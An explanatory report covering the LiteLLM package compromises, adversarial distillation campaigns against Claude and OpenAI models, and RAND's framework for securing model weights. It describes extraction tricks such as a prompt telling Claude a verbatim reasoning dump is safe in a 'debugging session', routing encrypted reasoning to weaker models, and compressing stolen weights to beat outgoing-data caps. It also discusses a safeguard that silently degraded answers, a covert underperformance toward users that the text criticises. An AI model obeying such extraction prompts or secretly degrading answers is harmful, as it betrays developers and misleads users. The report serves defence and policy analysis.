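After March, LiteLLM's developers separated the steps of their pipeline, began pinning its dependencies, adopted short-lived publishing credentials and signed their container images (packages that hold a program together with everything it needs to run). On 21 October 2026, the project's own release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026). Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) reports that it went out both on PyPI and as a container image. Its malware again ran every time Python started, according to *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026). Together, the two attacks are a better test of the common defences than either is alone.

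Pinning versions protected users both times, because all the earlier versions were safe. The best form is a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package, so that the installer rejects a file that has changed. In March, the project's official container image escaped because its versions were pinned. The March attack might not have happened at all if LiteLLM had pinned Trivy. But a lock file protects only the company that keeps it because, as FutureSearch points out, a package's publisher cannot impose one on the people who install it.

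Staying on an old version also leaves its flaws unpatched. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had a verified new release. It later disclosed an SQL injection flaw in its API key check that affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Users who pinned 1.82.6 and didn't later upgrade avoided the malware but remained vulnerable to the SQL injection.

**Delayed updates.** PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any version younger than, for example, three days. This would have protected users from both attacks, since the malicious versions were removed within hours, but three days would not have been long enough for postmark-mcp. A cooldown also works only if somebody examines new releases in the meantime. Security researchers do scan them, but the March attack was reported by a user whose machine had crashed. If the attackers'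 code had not caused that crash, the attack might have gone unnoticed for the full three days.

Urgent security fixes have to be installed without the usual wait for updates, and two popular update tools allow this by default. LiteLLM worries that attackers can now use AI agents to quickly work out from a published fix how to exploit the flaw it repairs. It therefore plans to give organisations the most serious fixes privately before publishing them. Anyone without early access will have to update quickly once a fix is public.

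In the March attack on LiteLLM, attackers got in through a security scanner, which is a reason to treat security tools like any other software and keep publishing passwords away from them. Users rather than scanners raised the first alarm, and PyPI acted on 13 user reports. PyPI also has an automatic quarantine that trusted reporters can trigger, which stopped a malicious version of another package, telnyx, in the same campaign. The quarantine came 3 hours 42 minutes after upload, longer than in the LiteLLM case, because the system has to wait for enough people to report.

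The results for the October version conflict. The LiteLLM entry in OSV (2026), a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, includes a note from Amazon's scanner, which found no code in 1.107.0 that steals secrets or opens a backdoor. Perhaps Amazon scanned a different file from the one Singh examined. If not, the scanner missed malware that the project has confirmed. Either way, a company that relied on the note would have thought 1.107.0 was safe to install.

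**Signing and provenance records.** A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file. A provenance record identifies the source code and pipeline that produced the file. Users could have caught the March attack by checking provenance, because nothing on GitHub matched the two malicious versions. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) makes the same point about packages that differ from their public source code.

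PyPI's Trusted Publishers system creates such records and replaces long-lived publishing passwords with credentials that expire quickly. FutureSearch believes it would have prevented the March attack. It would at least have left no long-lived password in the pipeline to steal. But LiteLLM could not simply have switched it on, because its pipeline ran on CircleCI, which PyPI does not list as a supported platform.

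These measures did not warn users about the malicious LiteLLM release in October. According to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026), the attackers used stolen GitHub login tokens to submit the release and approve it. The project's pipeline then signed it as usual, so the signature was genuine, and a provenance record would probably have named the right project. Better protection of the publishing step had made the developers' GitHub accounts the easier target. The project has since replaced its signing key and, according to LiteLLM (2026), switched in November to a method that needs no stored key. This removes one thing a thief could copy, but it would not have stopped the October release, because the pipeline signed it automatically.

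**Limits on what a package can reach.** All of these defences try to keep malicious code out, and in October the attackers got past the publisher's defences. Users can also limit what malicious code can steal if it gets in. If the freight company ran LiteLLM on a machine that held only the keys it needed and could contact only the company's AI providers, the March malware would have found little to steal and could not have sent it to the attackers' server. These limits take effort to set up, and a thief who did get an API key out could still run up a bill with it.

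Anyone who installed a malicious version has to assume that the attackers have every credential on the machine. PyPI can withdraw a package, but the stolen credentials keep working until their owners cancel them. The owners should cancel them all at the same time, which Aqua failed to do in March.

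## How are a model's abilities copied through its interface?

A rival can copy many of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by sending it a large number of questions through the API and training another model on the answers. There is good evidence that Chinese laboratories have done this to American models on a large scale, although most of that evidence comes from the American companies they compete with. It is much less certain how much these answers improved the Chinese models.

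### Training a student on a teacher's answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Suppose a laboratory wants its small model to answer freight questions as well as the model behind the email assistant. It sends the teacher thousands of freight questions, stores the answers, and trains the student to predict them one token at a time.

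The training program measures the student's error with a loss function. For a question x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the usual loss is

L = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far. The program adds up the natural logarithm of p for every token and reverses the sign to get the loss. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.05 adds about 3. The program then changes the student's weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this across all the stored answers.

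A developer who distils its own model can see the probability the teacher assigned to every possible token, such as 60 percent for "Rotterdam" and 35 percent for "Antwerp". An outsider usually sees only the token the teacher outputs, and has to ask the same question many times to learn that "Antwerp" was also likely.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier can collect and how much computing power it has for training. The number of outputs need not be enormous. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting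 10,750 examples to train a version of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

A teacher can also help train a student in ways the formula above doesn't describe. For example, it can score each of the student's attempts, which reinforcement learning requires. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria for this purpose. Other laboratories had Claude write practice tasks or clean up training data.

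### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

Suppose a container stays at a port for nine days, the first four are free, and each further day costs 90 euros, so the total charge is 450 euros. A student model trained on this figure alone learns little, because many wrong rules would also produce 450. A reasoning trace shows that nine minus four leaves five chargeable days, and that five times 90 is 450. Each step adds its own terms to the loss, so the student is also trained on the method and is more likely to calculate the correct charge for a container that stays twelve days.

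In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI tested how much the traces add. It trained two versions of one pretrained student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version was trained on the exact traces, and the other on what a customer normally sees (final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's tool use). After the first round of training, the version with exact traces usually did better, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). After further training, it did better only when it could use the largest amount of computing power tested, and it did worse than the other version with less.

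OpenAI takes the results as a reason to protect reasoning traces. The results also suggest that hiding the traces gives limited protection, because a copier can still learn from everything the developer sells openly.

### How copiers get hidden reasoning

Developers of leading models now show users a summary of the reasoning and hide the rest. The model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long conversation, so the API gives the customer's software an encrypted block, or a reference to the stored text, and the software sends it back with the next request. The customer can't read the block, but the developer's system turns it back into text for the model. An attacker who can get the model to write out that text doesn't need to break the encryption.

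Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, recovered the full trace by saving the reference from one conversation, opening a new one, and getting Claude to convert the reference back. Another organisation, which Anthropic doesn't name, asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into various languages. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) quotes a prompt that told Claude it was in a debugging session and that a character-for-character copy of its reasoning was expected and safe. One laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. Most failed, and it used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

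Independent researchers found that they could also pass a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same developer, which then wrote it out. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the researchers tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July 2026 and could no longer repeat the attacks after the companies acknowledged their report.

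According to Anthropic, Alibaba used a simpler method. It added a fixed instruction to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning in the visible, unencrypted part of the reply before the final answer.

### What Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese laboratory, MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for 13 million of them. In a June letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, as Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, reports. In September it named seven laboratories and gave volumes for five:

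| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

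The five figures add up to about 190 million, of which Alibaba accounts for four fifths. Adding the June letter's 28.8 million to this total would be wrong, because 36 of the 45 days the letter covers fall in the same May-to-July period.

The twelvefold rise from 16 million to 190 million in half a year is not a reliable measure of how much distillation grew, because Anthropic gave no start or end dates for the February campaigns, the two lists contain different laboratories, and Anthropic's detection may have improved in between. The figures for Alibaba alone are safer to compare. The June figure works out at 640,000 exchanges a day and the September figure at 1.6 million, so Alibaba's traffic probably more than doubled, provided that Anthropic counted the same way both times. OpenAI also reports that the pace of such campaigns on its platform rose significantly over the summer, according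 to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

The number of exchanges, each a request and its reply, is a poor measure of how much a laboratory learned. An agent can generate dozens while working on one programming task, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already extracted.

The number of exchanges per account varies enormously:

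| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, February disclosure | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 |
| Alibaba, 45 days, June letter | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 |
| Alibaba, its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | 3,500 | 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 |
| Moonshot, ten days of forwarded customer requests | Nearly 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |

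The count of 3,500 accounts covers only the busiest day of Alibaba's campaign. Anthropic kept banning accounts and others replaced them, so dividing the campaign's 151 million exchanges by 3,500 doesn't give a meaningful average per account. One pool that Alibaba used contained nearly 5,000 accounts.

Only Anthropic holds the logs behind these figures, and it has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with the laboratories it accuses. It also supports export controls, and its February post argued that distillation strengthens the case for them. But OpenAI's findings support Anthropic's account. OpenAI investigated a campaign against its own models in July and attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. It recorded 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and later linked a cluster of more than 15,000 users to similar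 prompts, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI doesn't know whether a single actor was behind all of it, and Tom's Hardware notes that the attempts did not necessarily succeed.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that researchers and companies openly describe training on the output of American models. Alibaba researchers wrote in 2025 that they had used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to make training material for small Qwen models. The documents confirm the practice but do not mention fake accounts.

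### Proxy networks

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Customers in China buy access from proxy services, which the trade calls transfer stations. A transfer station holds many accounts registered elsewhere, sends each customer's request through one of them, and passes back the reply. Anthropic sees an account that appears to be in another country, such as Singapore or Japan.

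Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, describes the trade that supplies these accounts. Some firms register accounts in bulk, others rent out foreign phone numbers for the confirmation message, and others handle payment. If a developer asks for identity documents, the suppliers forge them, and if it asks to see a person, agents travel to poor countries and recruit someone. Much of the demand comes from students, programmers and hobbyists, who pay as much as 70 to 90 percent less than the official price.

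The services can charge so little partly because they collect free credits for new users and split one subscription among several customers. According to Anthropic, they also use stolen payment cards and API keys. Some services cheat by sending requests to a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. And some keep copies of their customers' conversations and sell them to laboratories as training data.

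Hiding among these customers is a large part of the attraction for a laboratory. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. It calls such networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one Anthropic bans. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the service is meant to collect conversations.

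Shared networks also make it harder to tell who is behind a request. Some accounts that carried Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

### How linked accounts reveal a campaign

A single distillation request can look like ordinary use. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights supported by complete reasoning. A clerk at a freight company might send the same prompt to find out why deliveries to Hamburg run late. Request volume can look ordinary too. Accounts in Moonshot's relay averaged 56 requests each in ten days, no more than the clerk might send.

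The pattern is visible only across many accounts. Suppose 300 accounts each send 50 variations of the analyst prompt in a day. If 40 of them pay with the same card, and all 300 start and stop within the same few minutes, they are very unlikely to be 300 separate analysts. Anthropic found shared payment methods and coordinated timing among accounts in DeepSeek's traffic. It then used details of the requests to trace the accounts to particular researchers. In Moonshot's case, the details matched the public profiles of senior staff.

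Timing was part of the evidence that MiniMax was behind the campaign. Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to that model. Anthropic also compared the campaign with MiniMax's public product plans.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) advises developers to watch for signs of distillation, including new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could produce. Innocent customers can show the same signs. For example, a start-up may use its full allowance immediately if it launches its product on the day it opens an account.

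Linking the accounts also lets a developer ban them together. If it bans them one at a time, the network has time to replace each one. But even a mass ban may only interrupt a campaign. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

Laboratories spread their requests over several developers and cloud providers, so each company sees only part of a campaign. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore share technical details that help others recognise the same operation, such as network addresses or recurring prompts, with other developers and with government. These details are called indicators. OpenAI passed its findings on the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum. The agencies recommend that cloud platforms and the services that route requests between models also take part. A network address stops being useful as an indicator once the operation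 changes it, so sharing works best when it is fast.

### Data from real customers

Laboratories can also obtain a model's answers from people who had no part in the copying. SenseTime, another of the seven laboratories in the September report, bought transcripts from data vendors, according to Anthropic. The vendors had got them from apps and routing services that recorded their users' conversations with Claude. The developer can detect almost nothing in such cases, because real people asked the questions for their own reasons. Buyers also risk getting transcripts labelled "Claude" that came from another model, because some proxy services secretly substitute cheaper ones.

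Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, while the customers believed that Kimi or a DeepSeek model was answering. DeepSeek selected customers who used certain programming tools, and Moonshot saved at least some of the replies for training. Xiaomi answered its users with its own model, then replayed their saved sessions to Claude to produce training data. Most of the replays began as a free trial of Xiaomi's model was ending.

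Those customers are victims as well, because none of them had chosen to send their data to an American company. The forwarded requests contained names, company documents and working passwords. One user was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person in Chengdu, and another was handling data from a Russian government agency, including live credentials for a database. Anthropic's detailed description of these users' work also shows how much a model's developer can read.

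Restricting access to Claude's hidden reasoning would not stop the sale of ordinary conversations. Uren expects American countermeasures to have little effect because customers fund the grey market and the transcripts are a by-product. This forecast may be too pessimistic about reasoning traces, since a transcript contains them only if the user could see them.

### The defences of autumn 2026

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that new defences had cut the amount of reasoning that distillers extract from Claude by 90 to 99 percent. The defences restrict what customers can do with encrypted reasoning, block requests meant to extract it, and penalise accounts that keep sending them.

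Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains the restrictions. Attackers often edited the earlier part of a conversation so that Claude would print the reasoning that followed. The API now returns an error if the system prompt, tools or messages before a block of reasoning differ from those present when Claude produced it. On several recent models, a block can be used only by the account that created it or a linked account, so a banned laboratory can't use its collected blocks on new accounts. Anthropic also restricts moving reasoning from a stronger model to a weaker one with fewer safeguards, which was the route the independent researchers found.

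The check on edited conversations covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and two smaller models, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees most of the abuse there, but exempting older accounts probably makes them more valuable to proxy networks.

Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction requests, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes the same kind of design for jailbreaks. A classifier that uses little compute reads every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. If the first flags 50,000 of a million exchanges, the second reads only those 50,000. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it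 doesn't block anything by itself.

Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them in less than two hours, and sets lower usage limits for accounts that persist. Since 24 September it has also charged for blocked requests in areas where it estimates false positives at below 0.1 percent, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. This makes it expensive to try thousands of tricks, unless the attacker uses a stolen API key and the key's owner pays.

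The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic based its claimed reduction in extraction on reasoning tokens, so the figure excludes final answers and transcripts bought from vendors. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so a new method that evades detection would make the reduction look larger. No outside auditor has confirmed the reduction or the false-positive rate. Anthropic says it has yet to see a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new defences, and it expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other indefinitely.

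Even a real cut of 99 percent could leave enough exchanges to be useful. One percent of the exchanges on Alibaba's busiest day would be about 30,000, six times the number of o1 answers the Shanghai researchers selected for their whole project. A laboratory training a leading model would probably want far more, so the cut should still hinder it.

In November, OpenAI reported a larger improvement in its own tests, which used automated attackers that adapt to the defence. Attempts to recover the reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. These are success rates per attack in a test, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's estimate of what real distillers extracted.

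Copiers can also respond to one developer's defences by switching to another developer's models. Zhipu tried to distil cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another American laboratory. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

### What the defences cost legitimate users

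A false-positive rate just under 0.1 percent would wrongly block nearly 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. The risk per task is higher for agents, which send many requests for each task. If a task takes 200 requests and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 18 percent (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18). False alarms will be concentrated among customers whose work resembles distillation, and most others may never see one. Where Anthropic charges for blocked requests, the affected customers also pay for requests blocked by mistake.

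The limits on editing conversations also affect ordinary software. The freight company's assistant may shorten old emails in a long conversation to save space, or add a tool halfway through. Under the new check, either change can cause an error. The programmers can have the API drop the earlier reasoning, but the model must then redo some of it, at extra cost. Anthropic offers replacement functions for the most common cases. It also says it has given up significant revenue by turning distillers away.

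Visible errors tell customers that something has gone wrong, but one safeguard in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was meant to work without the user noticing. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the relevant part of the system card. If a classifier flagged possible distillation, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic told the user. The hidden safeguard applied to requests for help building leading language models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them. Fable 5 would still answer these, but Anthropic would quietly make it less effective, for example by altering the prompt. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic and didn't mention it in the launch announcement.

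An attacker who sees a refusal can change the request and try again, as the laboratory with 12,000 tricks did. Secretly giving a slightly worse answer reveals much less. But according to the essay, legitimate users can't report a false positive they don't know about, so Anthropic would have lost a main source of corrections. Safety researchers, whose work often resembles the development of new models, would not have been able to tell whether a poor result was their own fault or Anthropic's.

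After strong criticism, Anthropic made the safeguard visible by 11 June and had Opus 4.8 handle those requests too. Commenters on the essay said this came with more false positives. One got the weaker model while checking the mathematics in a published paper, and said they would not have known without the notice.

Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. This has the same drawback, because a paying customer who is wrongly suspected gets a worse answer without warning. An open refusal would be safer for a business that relies on the answers.

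### The replies, and whether copying is theft

China has publicly rejected the accusations and promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses the accusations to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware. In private talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Anthropic later accused it of forwarding customers' requests. Zhipu did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's October claims, and Alibaba did not respond to questions about its researchers' papers.

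The two sides disagree most about how much copying has contributed to the Chinese models' abilities. The US agencies call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, and an American official told Reuters it is the main reason the gap with US models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said distillation was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

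The agencies infer that distillation is important from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a large campaign shows how much a company wanted the data, not how much the data helped. Their advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 only that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but as written, the list can't explain how good R1 was at its release.

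Better evidence would come from training the same model with and without the copied data. Anthropic says it saw significant gains in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. These results make it plausible that the campaigns mattered a good deal, but they can't show what share of Qwen's or Kimi's abilities came from Claude. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

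People also dispute whether the copying amounts to theft. Distillation itself isn't illegal, according to The Straits Times, and the developer keeps its model. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their output to train competing models, but these restrictions are contract terms. (The section on what the law can do to attackers covers sanctions and new legislation.) Tom's Hardware adds that American developers have weak grounds to complain, since one could argue that they trained their own models on pirated books and scraped articles. It also cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own.

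That objection somewhat weakens the claim that learning from another company's output is wrong in itself. It does not excuse paying with stolen cards, using stolen API keys or secretly forwarding customers' private documents, which would be wrong even if the developer did not object to distillation. Many cases are less clear, such as a university group that buys access legally and trains a small model on a few thousand answers. Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection, according to one person who spoke to Reuters.

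## How are weights, keys and computing power stolen?

A thief who copies a model's weights has the model itself, not just the imitation that distillation produces, and the developer can't get the copy back. Anthropic expects its defences to stop most attackers, but experts doubt that any developer could keep out a state that made the theft a top priority. API keys and computing time are much easier to steal. Once somebody notices the theft, the owner can end it by cancelling the key or closing off the machine.

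### What a thief gains from the weights

The freight company can make a stolen mailbox password useless by changing it, but a developer has no similar remedy for stolen weights. Banning accounts or fixing flaws has no effect on a copy running on somebody else's machines.

Copying a model's weights saves a thief most of the cost of building the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the architecture, which is how the weights fit together, but may be able to infer it from the files.

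A developer can hide a pattern, called a watermark, in a model's weights to identify the model as its own. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that these watermarks require few resources and are reasonably robust. They only help after a theft, when investigators need to prove where a copy came from.

RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing news reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Public records don't reliably show whether anyone has stolen a leading model's weights since then. According to RAND, most state-level intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states never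 became public.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to get at weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. They defined five security levels, one for each class. Each defence is assigned to the lowest level at which attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks, and every level includes the defences of the levels below it.

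| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a dedicated system, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
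| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data even while a program is using it, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read the weights. Experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for routine use.

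SL3 is the first security level that covers insiders, so a company at SL2 might keep out a professional hacker but still lose its weights to an unhappy employee. Some experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's compromise is to let researchers run experiments on the weights through a restricted program that doesn't give them the files. Researchers can still do much of their work this way, though it will frustrate anyone whose experiment the program doesn't support.

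RAND defines each level by the attacker it should stop, and the listed measures are only an estimate of the minimum needed. A company could therefore implement every SL3 measure and still lose its weights to a criminal group. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible".

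Weights are at least a single set of files that a company can lock away. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to the know-how behind a model, which also exists in documents, code and people's heads. An employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation. (The section on what the law can do to attackers covers Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets.)

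### What level have developers reached?

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, part of its own safety policy. It designed the security half to protect weights against non-state attackers, a goal close to that of RAND's SL3. The measures include two-person approval for sensitive operations, control over which software staff computers may run, and limits on outgoing data.

By October 2026, Anthropic's public goals included a major hardening of its internal systems by July 2027. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company says it hopes and expects to remain highly protected against most attackers who try to steal weights, but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". The roadmap does not place Anthropic on RAND's scale. Anthropic has also removed some details from the public version to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but leaves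 outsiders with little to check.

Anthropic also no longer treats SL4 as a commitment of its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, the company now recommends SL4 for the whole industry. It argues that some measures make sense only if competitors adopt them too, because a developer that bears the cost alone may fall behind. GovAI notes that Anthropic has not lowered any existing protection. (A later section covers legal duties to secure weights, which would bind competitors as well.)

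Some laboratories appear to have had trouble with much lower security levels. *Security*, a talk on data centres published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights, although RAND's SL2 allows them only on servers. The speaker expected laboratories to phase this out.

SL5 remains a goal. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, calls for a national effort to reach it. In May 2026, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of requirements for AI data centres.

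In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes and was running real workloads on them to measure how much productivity it would lose. It had not added matching physical security, but planned to run some models for users in isolated environments soon. As an example of the inconvenience, RAND says that engineers at SL5 may not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault.

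### Limiting the data that can leave

Weights are far larger than most things a thief would want, so a defender can slow their theft by capping the rate at which data leaves the data centre. At 100 megabits a second, an ordinary speed for an office connection, a terabyte takes about 22 hours to send, and a developer could miss that over a weekend. At 1 megabit a second, the same theft takes about three months.

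A thief can shorten this by compressing the weights first:

| Cap on outgoing data | One terabyte | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 83 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 14 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 5.8 days | 22 hours |
| 0.1 megabits a second | 2.5 years | 58 days | 9.3 days |

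These times assume the thief can use the whole connection. A thief who has to hide among customers' traffic can use only a fraction of it.

Brown and colleagues argue that a thief could realistically compress a model by 16 to 100 times. Developers normally compress a model by a factor of up to four, because it has to run quickly. A thief can accept much more damage and repair it with further training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. The researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per weight, and after repair its accuracy on a general knowledge test was only 1.6 percent lower. They call this sixteenfold compression, but it is closer to fourteenfold if each original weight took the usual 16 bits.

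The evidence for a factor of 100 is weaker. It comes from a model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers could reconstruct its weights accurately after extreme compression, but they did not show that the model still worked as well. If larger models do compress better, as the researchers suspect, their size will protect them less from theft.

Brown and colleagues also estimate a thief's chance of finishing undetected. If the developer has a fixed probability p of noticing the theft each day, and the theft takes T days, the thief's chance is

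(1 − p)ᵀ

If a theft has a 1 percent chance of being stopped each day, a thief who needs 93 days to transfer the weights out succeeds 39 percent of the time. Compressing the weights sixteenfold cuts the transfer to 5.8 days and raises the chance of success to 94 percent.

In practice, the daily chance of detection, p, probably depends on how much data the thief sends each day. Halving that amount doubles the number of days the theft takes, so it helps the thief only if it cuts p by more than half. A slower theft also means the model is older by the time the thief has all of it. A two-year-old model may be useless to a competitor but might still help someone make a weapon.

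The cap must also leave enough bandwidth for paying customers. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 5,000 words. At roughly 30 kilobytes each, a million users receive about 30 gigabytes a day. An average cap of 2.8 megabits a second would be enough for this, and even if a thief could use all of it, stealing a terabyte would take 33 days. Images, speech and video need far more bandwidth, so a developer that sells them can't set its cap nearly as low unless it keeps its best models on separate machines. This may be one reason RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some called them extremely useful and nearly harmless to customers, while others called them ineffective and very harmful.

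Developers can also use compression. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that ordinary text compresses very well, generally better than weights do. A developer could compress answers before sending them and lower the cap on outgoing data to match. The paper also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one, which would ask the stronger model questions, receive very short replies and write the full answer. The stronger model would then send out very little data, but customers might get worse answers.

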